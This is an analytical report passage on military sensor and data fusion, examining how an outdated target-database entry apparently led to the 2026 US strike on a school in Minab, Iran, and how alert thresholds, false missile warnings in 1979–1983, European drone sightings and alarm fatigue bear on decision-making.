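Tests don't yet show how well the US Army's new battlefield network would work under full load or over jammed or intermittent links. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) cites an Army evaluation of an exercise in January and February 2026, which found the communications equipment resilient and effective but "not stressed to the fullest capacity". The Army left testing of the data layer over jammed or intermittent links to later events. It hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but it had no detailed schedule of which units would receive the network each year and no estimate of the total cost.

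Computing power is scarce as well. Updating a track takes little, but searching images and training models take a lot. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, Harper reports. The Pentagon has asked Congress to pay for computers in containers that could go to the front, and for data centres that the government would own and contractors would run. Local computers would let a unit keep processing its own sensor data after losing its link to headquarters, but it would still lack data from other units.

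### What auditors found in the Pentagon's programme

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the American plan to connect all five domains, was still in its early stages when GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) examined it. The original slogan was to connect every sensor to every shooter, but a senior Air Force official told GAO for the 2025 audit that people now largely regarded this as unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024 the programme's leaders published a list of 12 functions that its systems should perform, including tracking targets across domains and over time.

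The auditors welcomed the list but did not count it as the framework they had found missing. The Pentagon had requested more than $1.4 billion for the work for fiscal year 2025. Yet the services and regional commands were mostly building their own systems, and officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to the whole. The programme's leaders said they had no authority over the hardest problems, such as classification, and other officials did not know of anyone working on them.

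Some connections have clearly helped. After the Pentagon linked two large data systems, planners could immediately see whether supplies would support a proposed operation, instead of piecing this together from documents and slides. US Central Command said that data-sharing tools from one series of experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets a day. The audit includes no figure for how many of those targets were correct.

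The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to share the lessons of its experiments and to identify, assess and address the main obstacles. It only partly accepted a third recommendation, to create a framework for guiding investment and tracking progress. It argued that its existing process for managing investments could do this, though it had not yet fully applied that process to CJADC2.

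## Keeping the underlying intelligence current: the Minab school strike

Fusion software updates a ship's position every few minutes, but a building's entry in a military database may go unchanged for decades. If the building's use changes and nobody corrects the entry, every system that draws on the database repeats the error. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The evidence points to an American strike on a building that US military records still listed as part of a naval base.

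### How a building gets onto a strike list

In the United States, the process starts with an analyst who studies satellite images and other reports, decides that a group of buildings is, for example, a naval base, and enters its position and function in the official target database. That database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes several of the later steps from interviews with former military leaders. For a site chosen in advance, the sequence is roughly this:

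1. US Central Command puts the site on its list of possible targets, which it has built up over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and a site that someone has identified as a school comes off it.
2. Officers work out the coordinates that each weapon should hit.
3. Intelligence staff may check whether the evidence behind the target is accurate, a step called target vetting.
4. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at the targets again. If they notice something odd, they can have image software compare old and new satellite pictures in detail.
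5. A commander decides whether to strike.

Target vetting is optional under current doctrine, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process. Neither account mentions a deadline for rechecking a building on the target list.

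The later steps offer less protection than several independent checks would, because each reviewer starts from the same entry. Albergotti notes that reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare new pictures with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. If three people approve a target because the database lists it as a naval base, they are all relying on the same report.

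MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. The DIA plans to replace it with an automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the change is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, so an analyst can correct either one without changing the strike list. Old data had caused concern in earlier wars too. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson replied in general terms that the assigned analysts do thorough work.

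Some simple arithmetic shows why speed makes old records more dangerous. Suppose that one in 200 military buildings passes into civilian use each year and that nobody updates the records. After *t* years,

share of entries that are wrong = 1 − 0.995*ᵗ*,

which is about 1% after two years and 5% after ten. A headquarters that strikes 20 buildings a day from ten-year-old entries would hit about one civilian building a day. If software lets it strike 1,000, it would hit about 49. The software has not made any entry less accurate, but there are many more errors and less time for anyone to notice each one.

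### The strike and the death toll

The first reports of bombs falling on Tehran came at about 9:40 that morning. Teachers in Minab began calling parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press (AP) report *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Many bereaved parents later said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the attack. Witnesses said the first missile hit between 11:16 and 11:20 and the second less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties. The second missile hit a prayer room where some of the children had taken refuge.

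The Airwars count of the dead is the easiest to check, because its minimum of 157 includes only people identified by name. Of these, 123 were children, all aged 13 or younger. Its upper estimate is 168, the figure Iranian state media first reported. In April the local prosecutor reduced the official toll to 156, including a fetus. News reports differ on the count by the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, gives 157 dead, 123 of them children, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) also gives 157. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) says at least 156. A July letter from American senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), has the highest total, citing reports of at least 175 dead.

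Weapons specialists identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which neither Iran nor Israel is known to have. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that his staff had examined 39 reported incidents and that only the one in Minab "correlated with a US strike", but he did not accept responsibility. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us."

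The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the base next door caused the damage, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Amnesty International also found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the adjacent compound. The state of the database would be irrelevant if a missile had gone astray, but if someone aimed at the building, investigators have to explain why it was on the target list.

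### Ten years of visible changes

The building had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Reporters and researchers later reconstructed its history from satellite images and public web pages. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes some of the images, and Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) describes others in a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline goes further than the article, which lists three causes.

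| Date | What was visible | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the base are in one compound | The New Arab |
| 2016–2017 | A fence or wall separates them, and the school has its own entrance | The New Arab; Erfan |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | Erfan |
| 2025 | The school's website shows girls in class and at play, and the same coloured walls | Airwars, citing Reuters |
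| The months before the strike | Playground markings are still visible from above | Airwars, citing Reuters |

Reuters also found the school in a local business listing. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old images. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrance and the pitch were already there, so their age can't be the whole explanation. Either nobody studied the images closely or the people who did relied on the database's description of the site.

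Cooper has called the investigation complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. The sources agree that there was a military site there. Just Security, an American journal of law and security, notes that the block also contains buildings used by the Guard's navy, which were lawful targets. The database could therefore have been right about the compound but wrong about one building in it. A record that treats a whole compound as one facility cannot show that one of its buildings has a different use.

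### What unnamed officials say went wrong

Most of what the public knows about events inside the American military comes from anonymous sources. According to the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the entry. A US official similarly told the AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike and that the people who develop targets did not know about it.

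Three news organisations have now given much the same account, though they may have spoken to some of the same officials. If the account is right, satellites recorded the change and an analyst understood it, but the failure came in passing on the finding, which a sharper camera would not have fixed.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's software for developing targets had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, The New Arab reports. They said officials ignored the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. Analysts had been unable to update everything before the war began. The New York Times (2026) offers a possible reason for the backlog. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. When Trump made the navy a main target, the military needed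 records that analysts previously had little reason to keep current.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have caught the mistake. In late 2022 Congress directed it to set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office for reducing civilian deaths. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office drastically after he took charge. Bloomberg's sources said the cuts removed about 90% of the staff doing such work, leaving fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

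If a proper check takes half an hour, ten people can go through 1,000 targets in little more than a week, while one person needs about three months. But the cuts are only part of the explanation. Wes Bryant, who joined the center in 2024, told the AP that one of its tasks was to update the no-strike lists, the Pentagon's records of protected places such as schools and hospitals. The cuts stopped that work, but he said it was well known while he was there that the lists were already out of date. NPR reported in August that the Pentagon was exploring a partial restoration of the programme (linked in Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

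Maven's part in the strike is the least clear. Five people told reporters in March that the American and Israeli militaries were both using it in the war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, but Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own. Accounts of Claude, the language model inside Maven, differ in a similar way. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times says it helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

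Some of this may be a dispute about what "recommended" means. Albergotti's sources say that the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that the compound in Minab was probably already on a list. Maven could then have "recommended" the site by ranking an existing entry, without anyone using it to check whether the entry was accurate. It would be more worrying if Maven had analyzed recent images of the school and still proposed it as a new target. No public evidence shows which of these happened.

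### Who blames what

The main accounts of blame come from people with different knowledge and different interests.

| Who | What they blame | How the account became public |
|---|---|---|
| Officials involved in the Pentagon's review | Old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on Maven under time pressure | Anonymously, through Bloomberg (Erfan) |
| Palantir | It says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" | A company statement to Bloomberg (Erfan) |
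| Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign | The people who gather intelligence and build target lists | Mostly anonymously, through Semafor (Albergotti) |
| A former Pentagon official | Cuts to civilian-harm staff and Hegseth's emphasis on lethality | Anonymously, through the AP (The Philadelphia Inquirer) |

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not. This seems to contradict CNN's report that users ignored repeated warnings, but the two reports may concern different programs or different kinds of warning. A program can tell from the date alone that a file is old, but to warn that a site listed as a naval base has a playground, it has to compare the file with other evidence. Staff who knew that Maven drew on many sources could easily have assumed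 that it made such comparisons. A later section covers experiments on over-reliance, which test how readily people make that kind of assumption.

Palantir also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Its argument is reasonable about who supplies the data, since Palantir does not decide what the DIA enters in its records, but it explains less about what users had been told to expect. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. This proves that such a check was technically possible soon after the strike, but not that Palantir had promised one before.

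The reports about the analyst's note and the ignored warnings came months after Semafor's 18 March account, and both support its view that people made the decisive mistakes. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible for software set up to search for schools. But the military was already using AI when the strike happened, and software cannot catch a mistake in a record unless someone has set it up to check the record.

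Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. His account makes it harder to blame the failure on one administration or program, because the military had been losing targeting specialists for years before it gave those who remained a much faster system.

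In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision to strike. That would be consistent with all four accounts in the table. A person can approve a strike without knowing that the software has not checked the evidence.

### Published findings and an unpublished inquiry

In a report published in September, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes, as quoted in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). It identified the specific crime as launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission also said that American forces had acted recklessly before the strike, according to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not legally binding.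 The White House and the State Department rejected it.

The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and the mission concluded that the United States had not done so at Minab. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in March, based on reports that the data was outdated. The dispute is over what was feasible. The Pentagon could argue that reporters found the website and the business listing when they already knew they were looking for a school, while planners had a long list of sites and no reason to single out this one. Against that, the information was public, the planners had chosen the target in advance, and it would have taken only minutes to search for what was at those coordinates.

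Lotz reports that the mission asked American officials for information and a meeting but received no response. Its findings are therefore stronger on what happened to the building than inside Central Command. The Pentagon's inquiry should fill that gap. Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. According to The New York Times, investigators also examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame.

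The independent investigation went to Central Command in April. An official attributed the delay that followed to failures that went back years and needed further study, according to Egypt Independent. CNN reported that a separate review of the intelligence was also delayed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July senators demanded the findings within a week, and a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, and no public version appears to have come out by early December. By contrast, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained the operation in less than a month.

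Until the inquiry is published, the analyst's note, the ignored warnings and the misplaced trust in Maven remain claims by unnamed people. The visible changes to the building and the publicly available evidence of the school do not depend on those claims.

### Checks that could have caught the error

Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command now uses more public information in targeting and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. No one has published a test of how many bad entries the new functions find.

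Maven still cannot correct the official database. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the building from one strike list, the old entry stays in the database, where the next planner can use it. The 2019 note failed in the same way, because the correction was in one system and the strike list came from another. Whoever resolves a flag in Maven must therefore be able to change the original record, or at least attach a warning that every other system will display.

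An age limit on evidence would block a target when the newest evidence of its use is older than, say, two years. The age has to be measured from the date of the evidence. If it were measured from the last review, the Minab entry might have looked current, since people had reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The limit also has to stop the strike until somebody has looked at the target again, because a warning can be ignored. CNN's sources say officials ignored existing warnings about old intelligence. A commander could still override the block in an emergency, but only by signing for it by name.

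A two-year limit would have forced a review of the Minab entry, because the building had stopped being part of the base about a decade earlier. But an analyst in a hurry could still have opened a new picture, seen a building inside the old outline of the base and renewed the entry. At half an hour each, reviewing 1,000 expired records would take 500 hours, or about a week and a half for a team of eight, so the work has to start when planners draw up the list, well before anyone orders an attack.

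Automatically comparing records with public maps and new images can reveal errors that nobody suspects. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that a cross-check against services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. For Minab, software could have found the business listing, the website, or the wall and playground in the images. It would need to check each building separately, because a check of the whole compound could have correctly confirmed that a base was still there.

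Suppose that 20 of 1,000 listed buildings have become civilian, and that the software finds 16 of them but also flags 5% of the others by mistake. It would flag 65 buildings in total, and three-quarters of those flags would be false. That would be a poor result for an alarm that wakes an officer at night, but one analyst could check all 65 buildings in about four days. The software would still miss four civilian buildings, which might be clinics with no website or schools with no markings in the yard.

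An enemy who knows about the comparison can exploit it by registering a fake school at the address of a missile store, so a match on a public map should prompt a person to check the site rather than remove it from the list automatically. Staff may also make the more dangerous opposite error of treating the absence of a flag as proof that a building is military, as some at Central Command reportedly did with Maven.

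If each record had a named owner, the analyst's 2019 note could have gone to someone required to answer it. Any comment about a building, in whatever tool an analyst wrote it, would go to the record's owner, who would have to accept or reject it by a set date and give a reason. If the owner changed jobs, their account could not be closed until someone else had taken over the records.

Assigning each record an owner is probably the weakest of the three checks by itself. Given the DIA's priorities, someone responsible for thousands of low-priority Iranian naval sites might have let the note wait for years. Ownership becomes more useful if the owner must also confirm a building's current use whenever a planner moves it from the database to a strike list. In Minab, the owner would have had to open the record before the war, when it contained a seven-year-old note that the building had changed.

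## Deciding when to alert a commander

How certain a system should be before it alerts anyone depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Wrongly flagging a building in a database takes up half an hour of an analyst's time, whereas false warnings of nuclear attack sent American bomber crews to their aircraft twice in one week in June 1980.

### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the system alerts the commander, the alert is false with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *pM*. Alerting is cheaper when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

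*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a patrol flight costs €20,000 and a cut data cable costs €2 million. A false alarm wastes €20,000. A miss costs €2 million less the €20,000 saved by not flying, or €1.98 million. The system should therefore alert the officer on watch when the probability that a ship will cut the cable exceeds 20,000 / 2,000,000, or 1%, even if the ship is very probably innocent. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%.

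The cost of a miss includes only the loss that a timely alert would have prevented. If the patrol aircraft arrives in time to stop one saboteur in ten, an alert about a real saboteur prevents €200,000 of damage on average, or €180,000 after paying for the flight, and the threshold rises to 10%. The rule also requires *p* to be a true probability, and a detector's confidence score often isn't one.

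Designers tend to choose low alert thresholds. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" in safety systems, which aims to miss as few critical events as possible and produces many false alarms. Fear of lawsuits has led designers of hospital alarms to do the same, according to *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value*. A company that sells surveillance software has a similar incentive, since its customers will blame it for a missed attack but will pay for flights wasted on false alarms themselves. The commander should decide how bad a missed attack is compared with a wasted flight, because that depends on what matters to the force.

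### Ten hostile ships among 10,000

Suppose 10,000 ships cross a command's waters each day and ten of them are hostile. A detector catches 95% of the hostile ships and wrongly flags 2% of the others. On an average day it gives 9.5 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so its precision is 4.5%.

By the threshold rule, alerts of that quality are still worth sending if a miss costs more than about 21 times as much as a false alarm. In the example of the patrol flight and the cable, a miss costs 99 times as much. But no coastguard can fly 209 patrols a day. Once all the aircraft are in use, a wasted flight can leave a hostile ship unchecked, which costs far more than €20,000.

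A second sensor of equal quality changes the figures a great deal, depending on how the two are combined and whether they make the same mistakes.

| When the system alerts | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Hostile ships missed a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports a threat | 9.5 | 200 | 0.5 | 4.5% |
| Two independent sensors both report it | 9.0 | 4 | 1.0 | 69% |
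| Both report it, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 9.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 8% |
| Either of two independent sensors reports it | 10.0 | 396 | 0.03 | 2.5% |

If the sensors err independently, the probability that an innocent ship triggers both is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. However, the system now misses one hostile ship a day instead of one every two days. That is still much better than making a single sensor stricter. If the scores of hostile and innocent ships follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold high enough to cut one sensor's false alarms to four a day would also cut its hits to about 64% of hostile ships, so it would miss between three and four a day.

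Most of the benefit disappears when the sensors make the same errors. Two cameras on the same headland are exposed to the same glare, and both may report the same wave as a boat. The double-counted report described earlier is the extreme case, because it repeats every false alarm and leaves precision at 4.5%.

The reason a second sensor has not confirmed a threat also matters. If it examined the ship and found nothing, the probability that the ship is hostile falls from 4.5% to about 0.2%, well below the 1% threshold. If no satellite has passed overhead yet, the probability is still 4.5%. If the screen shows "unconfirmed" in both cases, the commander can't tell which probability applies.

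### Warning of a surprise attack

Attacks on a whole country are much rarer than hostile ships. Suppose an enemy attacks once in ten years, and a warning system gives a false warning on 1% of days. Over those ten years, or about 3,650 days, the system would give about 36 false warnings. Even if it never missed an attack, fewer than 3% of its warnings would be correct. The enemy can also cause more false warnings by holding exercises, as Egypt did before the 1973 war.

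To give only one false warning a decade, the system would need a daily false alarm rate below 0.03%. A buyer who wanted to be 95% confident of that rate from experience alone would need about 30 years of operation without a false alarm. Requiring agreement from a second, independent system with the same 1% rate would reduce false warnings to about one every 27 years, but the two systems' independence would be just as hard to prove.

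### American missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

The American missile warning system already required confirmation from a different type of sensor, and its false alarms show the benefits and limits of this check. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then looked for the missile itself. Because the satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every missile, they also reported many other heat sources on the ground and in the atmosphere that resembled a launch.

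Officers dealt with these signals in stages. Duty officers at four command posts first held a missile display conference. If the head of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, saw a possible threat, more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a threat assessment conference. The president would join only if there was a missile attack conference. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. There were two threat assessment conferences and no attack conference.

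One of the two threat assessments that year began on 9 November, when data simulating a Soviet attack appeared on the live warning screens. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that the error was revealed when other warning systems showed no launches. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce exactly how the error had happened.

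The next false warning of a large attack came at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, then more 18 seconds later. The duty controller ordered crews to start their engines. His staff had telephoned NORAD, which saw no missiles. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's command post began to receive its own warnings.

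Within minutes, officers at every command post had concluded that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Strategic Air Command could check what the sensors had detected because it received data on submarine-launched missiles both directly from the sensors and through NORAD's computers. Comparing the two could reveal an error introduced between the sensor and the screen, but not a faulty satellite, because both sets of data came from the same sensors.

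The cause was a 46-cent chip in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Technicians changed a computer program to recognise the fault. The fault returned on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The defence secretary told President Jimmy Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the new program had not immediately identified the fault.

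NORAD then stopped using the attack format for line tests and gave its staff a display of what they were sending to others. It also built a separate test site, which GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) said should prevent a repeat of the November error. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare the two data routes before sending crews to their aircraft. The comparison took time that the crews might not have, since a land-based missile would arrive in about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched missile sooner.

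Two of the other false alarms came from sensors that had detected real objects, not from faulty computers. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launch. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and the early path of one seemed to lead towards the United States. Checking whether an object was there would not have exposed either mistake.

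Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. They were less sure that the same people could have recognised a real attack among the false data. They recommended that one command continue to judge whether an attack was under way and another respond, so that the people weighing the evidence would not also be preparing to launch.

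The false alarms also had effects outside the command posts. On 3 June the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because preparations were already under way. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had complained to Carter about the November alarm. The National Security Archive quotes Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, who wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. A full estimate of *F* has to include the chance that the other side sees the bombers starting their engines and raises its own alert.

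### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of checking its warnings, decided that they were false. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, argue that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. Soviet engineers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to avoid such background light, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the base and the satellite lined up.

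Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that he also distrusted the satellites and that the ground radars showed nothing unusual. An empty radar screen was weak evidence at first, because radar could detect missiles only later in their flight. The satellites were supposed to give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars about 15, so waiting for the radars meant losing about half the warning time.

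Petrov's argument about the number of missiles was right, but it depended on a belief about how the enemy would attack. Israeli officers in 1973 held a similar belief that was wrong. If the Americans had planned to begin with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts, Petrov's reasoning would have delayed a correct warning.

The following year the Soviet Union apparently began to keep another satellite over the Atlantic, so that it could always see the American bases from two very different angles. Both satellites used the same type of sensor, but sunlight could not dazzle both at once. A second sensor of the same type can therefore be independent of the first for one cause of error. Because a shared computer can cause errors even in two sensors of different types, designers have to check each likely cause separately.

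### Unconfirmed drones over European airports in 2025

Officials could check the missile warnings within minutes, but many of the drone sightings that disrupted European airports in 2025 are still unexplained. Copenhagen Airport stopped flights for nearly four hours on 22 September, which affected 20,000 passengers, according to Chatham House's *A ‘Drone Wall’ is needed for Europe* (2025). A senior police officer initially blamed "a capable actor" who was showing off, as Daily Sabah's *Danish police probe drone incident that shut Copenhagen Airport* (2025) reported. After investigating for nine months, the police could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been there, according to Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026), in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*. The Danish armed forces separately concluded that drones had flown over military sites several times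 that month, which doesn't contradict the police finding about the airport.

DroneLife (2025) reports that unconfirmed drone sightings at Munich's airport led to 17 cancelled departures and 15 diverted arrivals in early October. Norwegian investigators closed their case on drone sightings at Oslo's airport for lack of evidence, according to Devdiscourse's *European Airports on High Alert Over Phantom Drone Sightings* (2025).

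The Dutch newspaper Trouw reviewed about 60 reported drone sightings in 11 countries, according to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025). Four involved confirmed Russian drones, at least 14 were other things, such as ordinary aircraft, ships or stars, and 40 could not be verified. Russian drones could therefore account for anywhere from 7% to more than 70% of the sightings. This evidence does not justify treating all the unconfirmed cases as false alarms or all of them as attacks.

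The same events can be recorded as fact in one place and remain an open question in another, as happened in Belgium. The country's air traffic control company, skeyes, recorded 46 unauthorised drone flights in 2025, including 24 in a wave in November, up from eight the year before. But sUAS News' *Pano Investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors had reached no firm conclusions about some 40 incidents, and that a video the defence minister had shared of a supposed drone over Brussels airport showed a police helicopter.

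In such a wave, one witness's report does little to confirm another's. Trouw cited heightened public and media attention as one reason for the false alarms. People who have read about drones near airports look up more often and take a distant light for a drone, so a single news story may have prompted all ten reports in one evening.

To decide whether to close over a possible drone, an airport needs an estimate of the danger from the drone as much as it needs a better detector. In an invented example, closing costs €5 million, a crash would cost €1 billion and a drone near the runway has one chance in a thousand of causing a crash. The expected loss from ignoring a real drone is then €1 million, so closing isn't worth €5 million even if the drone is certainly there. If the chance of a crash is instead one in ten, the expected loss is €100 million, and closing is worthwhile once the probability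 of a real drone exceeds 5%.

### How people respond to frequent false alarms

The threshold rule assigns a fixed harm to each false alarm, but each one can also make people less likely to respond to the next. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested this on 56 students who ran a simulated chemical plant. The students did arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers for faulty products. The researchers varied the share of correct alarms from 10% to 90% and told each student the true figure. Students earned two points for each right decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one.

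The students ended up responding to about 16% of alarms when 10% were correct, and to almost all of them when at least 70% were correct. Of the 35 students whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some and three responded to nearly all.

Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, but the students who ignored the alarms were acting sensibly. A needless response and a missed fault were equally bad for them, so they did best by responding only when a fault was at least 50% likely. Ignoring alarms also left them more time for the arithmetic. This suggests that a military system could fail even if everyone in it is rational. The designers set the threshold at 1% because a cut cable is so expensive, while the officer on watch acts as though it were 50% because superiors mostly notice whether paperwork is late. More training on the software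 would not fix that, but changing what the officer's superiors reward might.

In a second experiment, the students could check an alarm against the underlying data before deciding, and they ignored far fewer alarms. This held even when checking took more effort, though adding another task changed the results. An alert about the *Corvina* should therefore include the satellite image and the radar track, placed where a busy officer can easily look at them.

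People may behave differently when more is at stake. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, found that a system prone to false alarms made people check more often when the risk seemed high, both after alarms and when the system was silent. Research on drivers is mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, false alarms made people less likely to follow warnings, but the study cites simulator experiments in which the false alarm rate made little difference. A soldier who expects an attack may behave more like the people in the high-risk experiment than the students in the chemical plant. The student results are probably a better guide to how a soldier would behave on a quiet coast after months of false alerts.

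Hospitals have much more everyday experience with the problem. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* reports that 80% to 99% of alarms there are false. Many intensive care units turn off the sound on bedside monitors, without an obvious loss of performance. In an experiment with 30 care providers, *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* found that adjusting the alarm limits to each patient reduced the number of alarms and increased the share that staff dealt with. A surveillance system at sea would similarly need a separate threshold for each stretch of water instead of one default.

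### Alert loads in cyber security centres

Cyber security centres work with some of the lowest base rates. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites reports of a few hundred to well over 10,000 alerts a day, but also a median of about 100, with the largest organisations approaching 1,000. There is no standard way to compare centres, so the figures may count different things. Reviewing 1,000 alerts a day at five minutes each would occupy more than ten analysts on eight-hour shifts.

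About 0.01% of alerts at the large centre mentioned earlier were linked to real attacks, so an analyst there would expect to read about 10,000 alerts to find one that mattered. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* therefore measures alert fatigue partly by the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. If nobody reads an alert about a real attack, the attack is missed, even though a test of the detector would count it as detected.

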